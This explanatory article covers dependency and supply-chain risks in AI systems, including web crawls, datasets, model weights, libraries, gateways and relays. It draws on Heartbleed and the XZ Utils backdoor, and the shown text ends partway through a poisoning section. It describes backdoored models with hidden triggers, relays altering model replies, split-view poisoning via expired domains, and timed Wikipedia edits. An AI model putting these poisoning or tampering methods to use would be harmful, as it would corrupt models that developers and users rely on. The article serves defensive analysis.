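# Dependency fragility in AI systems: how weak links in data pipelines and open-source components expose large models to manipulation

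## The parts an AI system is built from

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chat assistant, learns to produce text from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people its developers never met. Other people also wrote most of the software that runs it. A dependency is anything made by others that a system needs while it is being built or while it runs, such as data, a model file, a code library or a service. Dependency fragility is the weakness that anyone who can change one of these parts can change the systems that use it, without breaking into them.

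Engineers call the whole arrangement a supply chain, as in manufacturing. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) sorts a language model's supply chain into libraries, datasets, models and applications. Suppose a railway company wants a chat assistant to answer passengers' questions about tickets and refunds. It downloads an open model instead of training one from scratch, trains it a little further on its own old correspondence, and uses the result to run the assistant on its website. It sends questions that are too hard for this model to a larger one, which it rents from a commercial provider.

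### Web pages and datasets

The makers of the downloaded model started with web pages, most of which they probably did not collect themselves. Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff, copies a large sample of the web roughly once a month and gives the archive away. The nonprofit cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl says its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the slightly smaller August crawl covered 33.1 million registered domains. The owner of each domain decides what the crawler receives, and many owners let strangers post.

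Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but this does not filter out dishonest pages. Common Crawl does not change an archive file after writing it, so planted text has to be on the page when the crawler visits. Some other datasets are distributed as lists of links, and each user downloads the pages again. This allows split-view poisoning, in which the page behind a link changes after the list's maker has looked at it.

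Developers discard most of the crawl when they turn it into a training set. *AICC* (2025), a paper on a new web corpus, describes a typical chain of filters. The first step uses hashes to remove exact duplicates. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so two pages with the same hash are copies. The next steps are a language filter, rules of thumb about text quality, blocklists of addresses and keywords, and a search for near-duplicates. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, address filters removed 0.9% of the documents, rules of thumb removed 76% overall, and the English-language filter removed another 2.5%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers another recent model, describes blocking domains already known to be malicious and using a classifier to remove content that the developers' policy prohibits.

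These filters are sensible for removing rubbish, but none of them, as described, tests whether a claim is true or who wanted it on the web. A fluent page on a domain with no bad record has no obvious reason to fail. This matters for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data to make the trained model behave as they wish. For example, a dishonest ticket broker might publish several hundred pages that call it the railway's official agent, hoping that a future assistant will repeat the claim.

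### The weights file

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training run, a computer shows the model text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make it slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. JoyAI-LLM Flash was pretrained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The resulting weights are the trained model. Its maker distributes them as files, usually through a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets for download.

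Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that shapes how a model behaves. The makers of the open model will have fine-tuned it to hold a conversation, and the railway company fine-tunes it again on, say, 20,000 answered letters. Passengers wrote half of that text, so even the company's private data contains writing from outsiders. Staff can read samples of it before training, which nobody can do thoroughly with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

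Such chains are common. In the collection that Ma and colleagues assembled from Hugging Face, 42.8% of the models rely on other models. The chains were hard to trace. Of 3,859 applications, 2,008 linked to the model they used and only 308 named their datasets directly. To identify the other datasets, the researchers had a language model read the written descriptions, then checked its answers by hand. A builder who wants to know what went into a downloaded model therefore relies mostly on what the uploader chose to write down.

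The company can run two checks on the weights file before accepting it. It can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the maker published. A match shows that the file arrived as published, but not what the model learned in training. The company can also ask the model a few thousand test questions. This will catch a model that is generally bad, but will probably miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, an assistant might recommend the dishonest broker only when a question mentions one obscure station. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, describes training data with hidden triggers as one way to make a backdoored model, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public hubs as a way to spread one.

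### Libraries, gateway and application

To run the model, the company needs serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. The serving software needs libraries, which come from a package registry, a public site from which a single command downloads and installs code. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* that a developer who installs a package also brings in its transitive dependencies, the dependencies of a dependency, which nobody chose directly. If the company picks a library for reading PDF files and that library needs another one for images, both end up on the server. The requirements files of the applications that Ma and colleagues studied listed 6,089 library versions, and resolving their dependencies added 2,773 more.

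*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open language models and found that it uses 482 different packages, 94 of which come with Python. About 60% of the packages appear in only one project, while a few, such as the machine-learning library torch, appear in more than 40. Only 30 of the 52 projects included a file listing their dependencies. For the other 22, anyone who wants the list has to work it out from the code.

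Such a file can also pin a dependency, which means fixing its exact version, ideally with its hash, so that new releases are not installed automatically. If the file specifies version 2.1.0 and a hash, only that exact release can be installed, whereas "2.1 or later" allows whatever the maintainers, or someone using their account, published last night. Pinning also keeps repairs from being installed automatically, and it does not help if the chosen version was bad to begin with. The company can look up known flaws in libraries in public databases, but Ma and colleagues found no standard equivalent for models and datasets and had to search user discussions instead.

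A gateway, such as the open-source library LiteLLM, sits between the railway's website and the models. LiteLLM's *What Is an AI Gateway?* describes a single address to which applications send every request. The gateway confirms who is asking, picks a model, attaches the right credentials, passes the answer back and records the usage. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a person or a program. For example, anyone with a copy of the railway's key for the commercial provider can send requests in the railway's name and on its bill. A gateway that connects to several providers needs a key for each, which makes it an unusually attractive target for theft.

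Some users rent this function from a third party, often called a relay or router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives the usual reasons: fewer keys to manage, lower cost, and a fallback when one provider is down. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on one large routing service and counted 25 interactive ones where a user might want to set a different endpoint. Of those 25, 23 allow it.

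The company probably built only the last layer, the application, which consists of the website and the standing instructions sent to the model before each question. Its programmers review and test this layer as they would any other code.

### Pages and tools at the moment of answering

The assistant keeps taking in outside material after launch. When a passenger asks about a cancelled train, the application fetches the current timetable notice and passes it to the model with the question, a process called retrieval. The company may also let the model call tools, such as a program that issues refunds, which makes the assistant an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text.

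A builder typically approves a source or a tool once, but its content can change every day. Hashes help less here because some content, such as a timetable page, is supposed to change, and a new hash doesn't show whether anyone tampered with it. People also share add-on "skills" for agents through public collections. The *Systematic Survey* cites work in which a single malicious entry spread to every agent that installed skills automatically, with effects on meaning that checking hashes does not reveal.

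| Part | What comes in | Who can change it | What might reveal a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Pages from tens of millions of domains | Site owners, and anyone who can post on a site or take it over | Comparison with an earlier copy, if someone kept one |
| Filtered dataset | Crawl archives, lists of links, older datasets | Its maker, and anyone holding the maker's upload key | A different hash, if the builder recorded the old one |
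| Fine-tuning data | Letters, sample conversations | Staff, contractors, the people who wrote the letters | Reading samples |
| Weights file | A model from a hub | Its maker, the makers of the models behind it, anyone holding their keys | For a swapped file, the hash; for trained-in behaviour, tests that may miss the trigger |
| Libraries | Packages and their transitive dependencies | The maintainers of every package, anyone holding their keys | A failed hash check, a public security notice |
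| Gateway or relay | Library code, or a rented service | Maintainers, the operator, an intruder on the server | Code review for one's own gateway; comparison with direct replies for a rented one |
| Fetched pages and tools | Documents, tool results, skills | Page owners and tool publishers | Logs of what the assistant fetched |

### Two kinds of harm

Machine compromise means that an attacker's code runs on a computer or that secrets leave it, as when a malicious library copies the railway's keys to a stranger's server. Model manipulation means that the model's outputs change in the way the attacker wants, as when the assistant sends passengers to the dishonest broker. Manipulation can happen without any foreign program running or any password being stolen, so a security team that looks only for those signs will miss it.

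The parts differ in which harm they most readily cause. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) argues that flaws in software components are more likely than flaws in datasets or models to compromise a system directly, through data breaches or unauthorised access. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* similarly contrasts attacks on web software, which inject malware that runs, with attacks through a model's supply chain, which change the model's behaviour. The kind of part is a reasonable guide to the harm but not a certain one, because a dataset can come with a loading script, which is code. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) mentions nine malicious loading scripts on Hugging Face.

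Public records of security flaws mostly describe them in conventional software terms. Shifat and colleagues examined 295 advisories on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, that mentioned language-model components. The advisories have fields for the affected package, the severity and the type of coding error, but none for whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to sort all 133 affected packages by hand.

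### From the machine to the model, and back

An attacker who has compromised a machine can often go on to manipulate a model, most directly through the gateway, which routinely changes messages. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* explains how an operator can add one function that edits each request before it reaches the model and another that edits the reply before the user sees it. One sample function swaps the requested model for a different one. Another returns a fixed sentence that no model wrote, in the same format as a normal answer. Operators can use such functions for legitimate purposes, such as blocking forbidden requests. An intruder who can alter the gateway's code can make the same changes without touching the weights file, so the file's hash still matches.

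Encryption does not stop a relay from altering a model's replies. Luo and colleagues explain that the relay sits between two encrypted connections, one from the user and one to the provider, each with its own credential. The relay must decrypt a message to forward it, and nothing in the reply ties it to the model that produced it. They propose that the provider sign the parts of a reply that an agent will act on, so that a small program on the user's side can reject anything altered on the way. The scheme caught every altered reply in their tests, but it needs providers to take part, and Luo and colleagues report that providers do not currently attach such signatures.

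Without signatures, a customer can only check a relay by comparing its answers with those from the official service. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to 20 relays and to the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, answers differed from the official ones by more than the test allowed at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. The researchers confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened replies, but this is only partly reassuring because the requests were harmless and self-contained, and a dishonest operator could avoid tampering whenever it recognised a test. A difference in answers also can't identify its cause, since a substituted model, changed instructions and an old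 stored answer can all look alike to the customer.

The other route is through stolen credentials, and the case for it rests on reasoning. Suppose a malicious library on a developer's laptop copies the key the developer uses to upload to a model hub. The thief could then upload a different dataset or weights file under a name that people trust. Users who pinned the old hash are safe, but those who take the latest version will get the replaced file. If the thief can also edit the page that displays the hash, new users who check it will find that it matches the replaced file. Cancelling the key stops further uploads, but a model already trained on the replaced data must be retrained or restored from an older copy.

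An altered model reply can also harm the computer that acts on it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* notes that a coding agent's replies may contain file edits, shell commands and changes to dependencies, so a router that alters them can change a software project as well as the text its developer reads. An altered reply misleads a passenger if the railway's assistant only displays text, but if the assistant can run commands on the company's server, the reply can install the attacker's code there, including a new library that nobody at the company picked.

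## Why shared parts are weakly defended

An attacker who wants to harm the railway company through its assistant can start with any part of the system, and has every reason to avoid the parts the company guards best. The general argument that this makes AI systems fragile runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses where to attack, while the defender has to cover everything.
2. A product has many parts, and outsiders make most of them.
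3. Very few people, many of them unpaid, look after some of those parts.
4. From some of these thinly staffed parts an attacker can reach something worth having, such as the railway's keys or the assistant's answers.

If a company spends heavily on protecting the model but little on the rest of the system, the system is about as safe as its weakest reachable part. An attacker who wants to take over the server might target a small compression library, while one who wants to change what the model says might target a collection of web pages.

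### The arithmetic of many parts

Suppose a product has n parts, and attackers compromise each of them with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. One part gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 parts and p = 0.1%, this comes to 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. With 80 parts, it is about 8%. Nobody has measured p, so the 0.1% is only an illustration, but 300 parts is realistic. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical application depends on dozens to hundreds of packages.

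Adding the model as one more part, with a risk of 1%, ten times that of any library, raises the total to 26.7%. If the company spends its whole security budget on the model and removes that risk, the total falls to 25.9%. If it instead halves the risk of every library, the total falls to 14.8%.

The saying about the weakest link understates the risk here. The weakest library in the example has a risk of 0.1%, but the whole system has a risk of 26%, because the other libraries can fail too. An engineering textbook hosted by Technocrazed describes a design team that wrongly assumed its system would be exactly as reliable as its least reliable component. The saying is roughly right when one part is far worse than the others. If one library has a risk of 20% and the other 299 have a risk of 0.01% each, the total risk is 22%.

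The formula also assumes that parts are compromised independently, which is unrealistic when they share maintainers (the people with the right to publish new versions), build tools or credentials. Suppose 30 people maintain the 300 libraries, ten each, and stealing one person's password compromises all ten of their libraries. If each password has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one compromise drops to 3%, but the expected number of compromised libraries stays at 0.3 a year. The losses are rarer but larger, and they hit every company that uses those libraries at the same time. In practice, p would also rise above 0.1%, because a password that opens ten libraries is worth more effort to steal, and a machine compromised through one library may hold the credentials for another.

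AI coding assistants may add to the overlap. Wang and colleagues gave ten language models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and looked at which library versions they chose. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks where it named versions included at least one with a publicly known flaw. All ten models converged on the same small set of risky releases, so unconnected companies could end up with the same vulnerability.

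### Who has a reason to do the work

Economists would call the reliability of a shared library a public good, because everyone can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it. The standard worry about such goods is free riding, in which people leave the work to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the problem depends on how individual contributions combine. They may add up, or only the largest may count, which is the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when each person on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall.

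Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems. In his model a system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. Person i gains v_i if the system works and pays c_i for each unit of effort x_i, so the expected payoff is

P(F)·v_i − c_i·x_i

Each person adds effort until the burden of another unit would outweigh its benefit to them, which happens where v_i·P′(F) = c_i. Someone who has a lot to gain, or who finds the effort easy, keeps adding effort for longer.

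Suppose, for illustration, that P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Someone whose effort alone determines reliability would then stop when it reached 1 − c/v. If a working system is worth v = 100 to the railway company and v = 2 to the volunteer who maintains a library it uses, and a unit of effort costs either of them c = 1, the railway would stop at 99% and the volunteer at 50%.

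| Rule | Who decides the outcome | Reliability if each acts alone | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (sum) | The railway; the volunteer does nothing | 99% | 99.02% |
| Weakest link (minimum) | The volunteer | 50% | 98% |
| Best shot (maximum) | The railway; the volunteer does nothing | 99% | 99.02% |

The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work under total effort and best shot, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level, so the railway gains nothing by working harder on its own part. The 50% outcome is the best that can last when each acts alone. Worse outcomes can last too, because neither person gains by doing more than the other.

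Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and most under best shot, which seems to contradict the argument about fragile systems. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can leave the work to someone else, because their own failure would make everyone fail. Varian likewise finds that the rule produces the reliability that is best for all when people are identical, but this result disappears when their stakes differ, as those of a company and an unpaid volunteer do. If members have different costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive.

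The railway could pay the volunteer, but a thousand other firms use the same library and their contributions add up, so each would prefer that another firm paid. If the library is worth 2 to each firm, they will together stop at a reliability of 50%, the same level as one firm alone, while the best level for all of them is 99.95%. Open-source software therefore combines two of Varian's cases. Users' efforts add up within one library, where most users free ride, and the worst-maintained library in a product can determine the result.

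Varian also adds an attacker to the model, whose effort cancels the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost, relative to what is at stake, is lower than the attacker's. If it is higher, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. This puts the volunteer at a disadvantage, because they stand to lose very little personally, while the attacker stands to gain access to every product that contains the library. Varian considers legal liability as a remedy and shows that a weakest-link system needs a negligence rule, under which anyone who took less than a set level of care pays for the damage. The common open-source licences disclaim liability, which is understandable because developers are giving their work away.

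### How concentrated the work is

The best-known measurements come from npm, the JavaScript registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies between 676,539 packages, using data up to April 2018. The average package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but it brought in about 80 through transitive dependencies, controlled by about 40 maintainers. Five packages were each a direct or indirect dependency of more than 134,000 others.

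They then counted how many packages each maintainer could affect by publishing a bad release. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018. To estimate the damage from several stolen accounts, they picked maintainers one at a time, always choosing the one who could affect the most packages not already counted. The first 20 could together affect more than half of the packages on npm.

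These figures are eight years old and concern JavaScript, whereas most AI software uses Python. They also show who could do damage, not how well those people protect their accounts. Newer counts do suggest that many projects still have few maintainers. Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security (2025), found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million open-source projects tracked by ecosyste.ms have a single maintainer. The number is unknown for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten of the projects with a known number depend on one person. Many of those are presumably abandoned experiments that nobody uses. BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* quotes a more relevant figure from Bressers, that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages have one maintainer.

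Training data is concentrated too. The 64% figure for language models trained on Common Crawl comes from *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), and the true share may be higher because some developers disclosed too little to tell. More than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT descends from, came from Common Crawl. Most developers relied on a handful of versions of the archive that others had already filtered, such as Google's C4, rather than filtering it themselves.

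When Baack collected his data in 2023, Common Crawl had three employees, about a sixth of its present staff. Its founder's family foundation still provides most of its money. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023, a small fraction of what a large training run costs. Having few staff limits how much they can check by hand, though it does not prove that the archive is badly protected. According to Baack, the staff intervened manually only to deal with spam.

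The company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 open-source maintainers in mid-2024. According to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, 60% were unpaid, and Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports the same share for 2023. Of all respondents, 44% were unpaid but would have liked some pay, 16% were unpaid and did not want any, and 24% did the work as part of a salaried job.

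Paid maintainers reported better security habits than unpaid ones. According to *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior*, 53% of paid maintainers had several people review each change, compared with 27% of unpaid maintainers. Despite its title, the survey can't show that pay caused the difference. Projects that attract money probably also attract more helpers, and a one-person project can't have several reviewers. Tidelift also has an interest in the result, because its business is paying maintainers on behalf of companies.

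### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet connections, and by the early 2010s a large share of web servers relied on it. At the end of 2011 it gained a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that a quiet connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. A volunteer wrote the code and a core developer reviewed it, but neither noticed that it never checked the stated length against the real one.

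Anyone could therefore send a message of a few bytes and claim that it was 64 kilobytes long. The server would return those few bytes, followed by whatever was next to them in its memory. This could include passwords, other users' messages and sometimes the server's secret key. The request left no trace in ordinary logs, and an attacker could repeat it as often as they liked.

OpenSSL released the flawed version in March 2012. Two years later, Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw. The project announced it and released a fix on 7 April 2014. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Their operators had to install the fix and also replace their keys, since nobody could tell whether someone had already copied the keys.

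Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote soon afterwards that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. It also earned some money from consulting. Firms worth many billions of dollars were using the library, and any of them could have paid for a second full-time developer. Within weeks, several did so through the Linux Foundation (2020). Its Core Infrastructure Initiative later supported the security of critical open-source projects.

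More money may not have prevented Heartbleed, because well-paid programmers make the same mistake, but a better-staffed project might well have found it in less than two years. The case also fits Varian's account of total effort fairly well, since one of the two discoveries came from Google, a user with a great deal to lose, while almost everyone else waited.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but in XZ Utils someone deliberately exploited the thin staffing. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and Lasse Collin had maintained it for over a decade, largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, with almost no history elsewhere, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to add another maintainer. Collin replied that he had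 long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Investigators widely suspect that the same people ran the complaining accounts, but nobody has publicly established this or who was behind the name Jia Tan.

On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ, which contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a computer rather than hidden behaviour in a model. Most of the malicious code was inside compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were in the release archive but not in the public source code, so reading only the source code would not have revealed them. Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble complete operating systems, build their packages from such archives. During the build, the instructions altered XZ's compression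 library.

The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not need XZ, but several distributions had modified it to work with another system component that loaded XZ's library. Once loaded, the altered library replaced a function involved in checking keys. The holder of one secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in, while everyone else's logins worked as before.

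Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was measuring performance on a test version of Debian, one of the large Linux distributions, when he noticed that logins were using far too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of the 0.3 he expected. He also remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ's library, warned the distributions, and published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and a few fast-moving distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has reported an attack that used it.

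Wang and colleagues mention XZ Utils alongside Log4Shell and SolarWinds to show that one bad version can lead to compromise on a global scale, although XZ could have reached that scale but did not. The personal blog youngju.dev (2026) argues that the real cause was that so much infrastructure relied on one person's unpaid labour. This is reasonable, but a salary alone would not have exposed a patient impostor. A second trusted maintainer might have helped more, by removing the pressure to accept the first volunteer who stayed.

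In 2018 a stranger offered to help with event-stream, an npm package that its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer had much interest in. The stranger obtained the right to publish it, removed Tarr and added malicious code. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* quotes Tarr's explanation that it "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that 5,466 other packages depended on event-stream, directly or indirectly, and that 1,165 packages had at least as many dependents.

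Increment contrasts npm's practices with Debian's, where new developers must find a mentor and meet an existing member in person. Debian still shipped the XZ backdoor in its test versions because it checks the identity of its own developers, not of everyone whose software it packages.

### Where the argument is weaker

Defenders of open source reply that popular shared code has more readers than private code. The XZ case partly supports them. Freund, who had no part in writing the library, could still examine it, which would have been much harder with a closed product. But he found the backdoor because he was curious about a half-second delay, and nobody had assigned him to look. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that giving more people the same checking job can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 vulnerability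 reports on Python packages, which found that flaws often took more than three years to surface and that over half were still unfixed when they became public. The evidence shows that scrutiny of shared code is slow, but there are no comparable records for private code, which may well be worse.

Defenders often catch malicious releases within hours, which greatly reduces the risk to users who update infrequently. Suppose that every compromise in the earlier example were a bad release that stayed available for six hours, and that the railway updated its libraries at one random moment each week. It would install a given bad release with a probability of 6/168, or 3.6%, and its yearly risk would fall from 26% to about 1%. An automated build that fetched the newest versions every hour would lose this protection and install nearly every bad release. Slow updating would not have helped with Heartbleed,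 which was in OpenSSL for two years, or reliably with XZ, whose bad releases were available for five weeks.

Large AI laboratories can also keep their own copies of the libraries they use and review changes before accepting them. Varian's model suggests that they should, since they have the most to lose. A private copy protects against someone swapping a file later, but if it automatically collects each new release, it will collect the bad ones too. Reviewing changes takes a lot of work. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking one new release of each of the 400 most popular npm packages would mean reading over 100,000 changed lines. Because dependence is concentrated, reviewers can start with the packages that matter most. By the same researchers' estimate, vetting the 1,500 packages that others depend on most would cut the number of unvetted packages behind an average installation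 to a tenth. The railway company has no team to do this, and benefits from a laboratory's review only if the laboratory reports what it finds.

The 26% figure counts every library, but many may give an attacker no route to anything valuable. If only 30 of the 300 did, the yearly risk would be about 3%. How many libraries count depends on the kind of weakness. An accidental flaw does harm only if the product uses the faulty code and an attacker can send input to it, so a bug in the code for an image format that the railway never handles may not matter. Malicious code is much less restricted. Zimmermann and colleagues note that an npm package can run a script during installation with all the permissions of the user who installs it, and that once loaded it has the full privileges of the application.

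Companies can also easily misjudge which parts an attacker can reach. Before March 2024, few administrators would have listed a compression library among the things that could let a stranger into their servers. A company can rely less on such guesses by separating the parts. If the railway runs its PDF reader in an isolated process, with no network connection and no access to keys, a bad release can still corrupt the extracted text, but it cannot send the company's credentials to anyone.

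## How web pages become training data, and how outsiders can change them

A company can't isolate a model from its training data the way it can isolate its secret keys from a PDF reader, because the data shapes the model. Anyone who gets a page into the training set can influence the model without breaking into a computer. How hard this is depends on how people build and distribute datasets.

### From crawl to dataset

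Makers of text datasets usually start with Common Crawl's archive. They extract the readable text from each saved page, which removes menus and other clutter, then apply filters and delete duplicates. They publish the remaining text as files, so everyone who downloads the dataset gets the same text. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection behind the Olmo 3 model, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open datasets.

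Datasets for image models often work differently. These models learn from pictures paired with captions. The best-known public collection of such pairs is LAION-5B, made by the nonprofit LAION. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) outlines how LAION built it. LAION searched Common Crawl's pages for image links with alt text, the short description a page's author writes for people who cannot see the picture. A model called CLIP scored how well each picture matched its text, and other programs labelled adult content and watermarks. LAION then published more than five billion links and captions, without the pictures.

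The list does not record where a picture first came from. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that the extraction keeps the address of the image file but not the page where the image appeared, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that the original source is often unknown.

Publishing links instead of images avoids copyright and privacy problems and saves storage. For the largest collection of DataComp, a project that compares ways of building image datasets, the basic list takes up 3 terabytes, while the images take up 450 terabytes. Each user runs a program, usually the free tool img2dataset, that visits the links and saves whatever it finds there. This may happen years after the curators looked at the images and chose them.

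### Split-view poisoning

A list of links fixes the address and caption of each image, but whoever controls the address decides which image a downloader receives. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied a cheap way to gain that control. People rent domain names, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can register the name. Suppose a hobbyist's website had 5,000 photographs of trains when LAION made its list, and the hobbyist later let the domain expire. A stranger who registers the domain can put any picture at those 5,000 addresses. This is called "split-view" poisoning because later users see different images from the ones the curators saw.

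The attacker cannot change the captions but can choose which domains to buy based on them. To make a model mistake a particular photograph for an apple, the attacker can buy domains whose images have captions mentioning apples, then serve the photograph at each of those images' addresses. The researchers tried this on a private copy of LAION-400M, an earlier list of about 400 million images. When they replaced 1,000 images for each target, the trained model mislabeled the chosen photograph for six out of ten targets.

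To find out how much an attacker could buy, they looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found nothing, and as buyable only if a company that sells domain names also listed it. They left out names that speculators already held. They then ranked the domains by images per dollar and worked out what $1,000 would buy. These are the results for six of the datasets:

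| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
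| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

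The most quoted figure is that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost about $60 a year at July 2023 prices. That is 40,000 of the 400 million images, or more than 600 per dollar. Further images cost more because the attacker first buys whatever gives the most images per dollar. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images, which is 200 per dollar. Either amount is far more than the 1,000 images that the apple experiment needed, although those had to have suitable captions.

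An attack on an old list works only if people are still downloading it. To check whether they are, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, sent requests to all six domains, and directed at least half of its requests to images in that dataset. This misses anyone who split the download across several machines or wanted only part of the list. They still counted more than 800 downloads, though the paper gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another.

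The researchers never sent anyone a poisoned image. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so users were no worse off than if the domains had stayed dead. Each domain's front page described the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but no former owner asked for one back.

To see whether anyone had already carried out the attack, they also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, which a speculator was using to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but about 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly by August 2022, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand domains, so a careful attacker could easily have escaped notice.

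### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers its text as complete copies, called snapshots, so everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same version. Volunteers undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. But a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied, even if someone corrects the live page a minute later. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied.

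When Carlini and colleagues studied it, the English Wikipedia began a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each took a block of articles and copied them in numerical order, which took nearly a day in total. They worked at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours after the start of one snapshot would be copied about five hours after the start of the next. If t₀ is the start of a snapshot and t the time at which it reaches a given article, then

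t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

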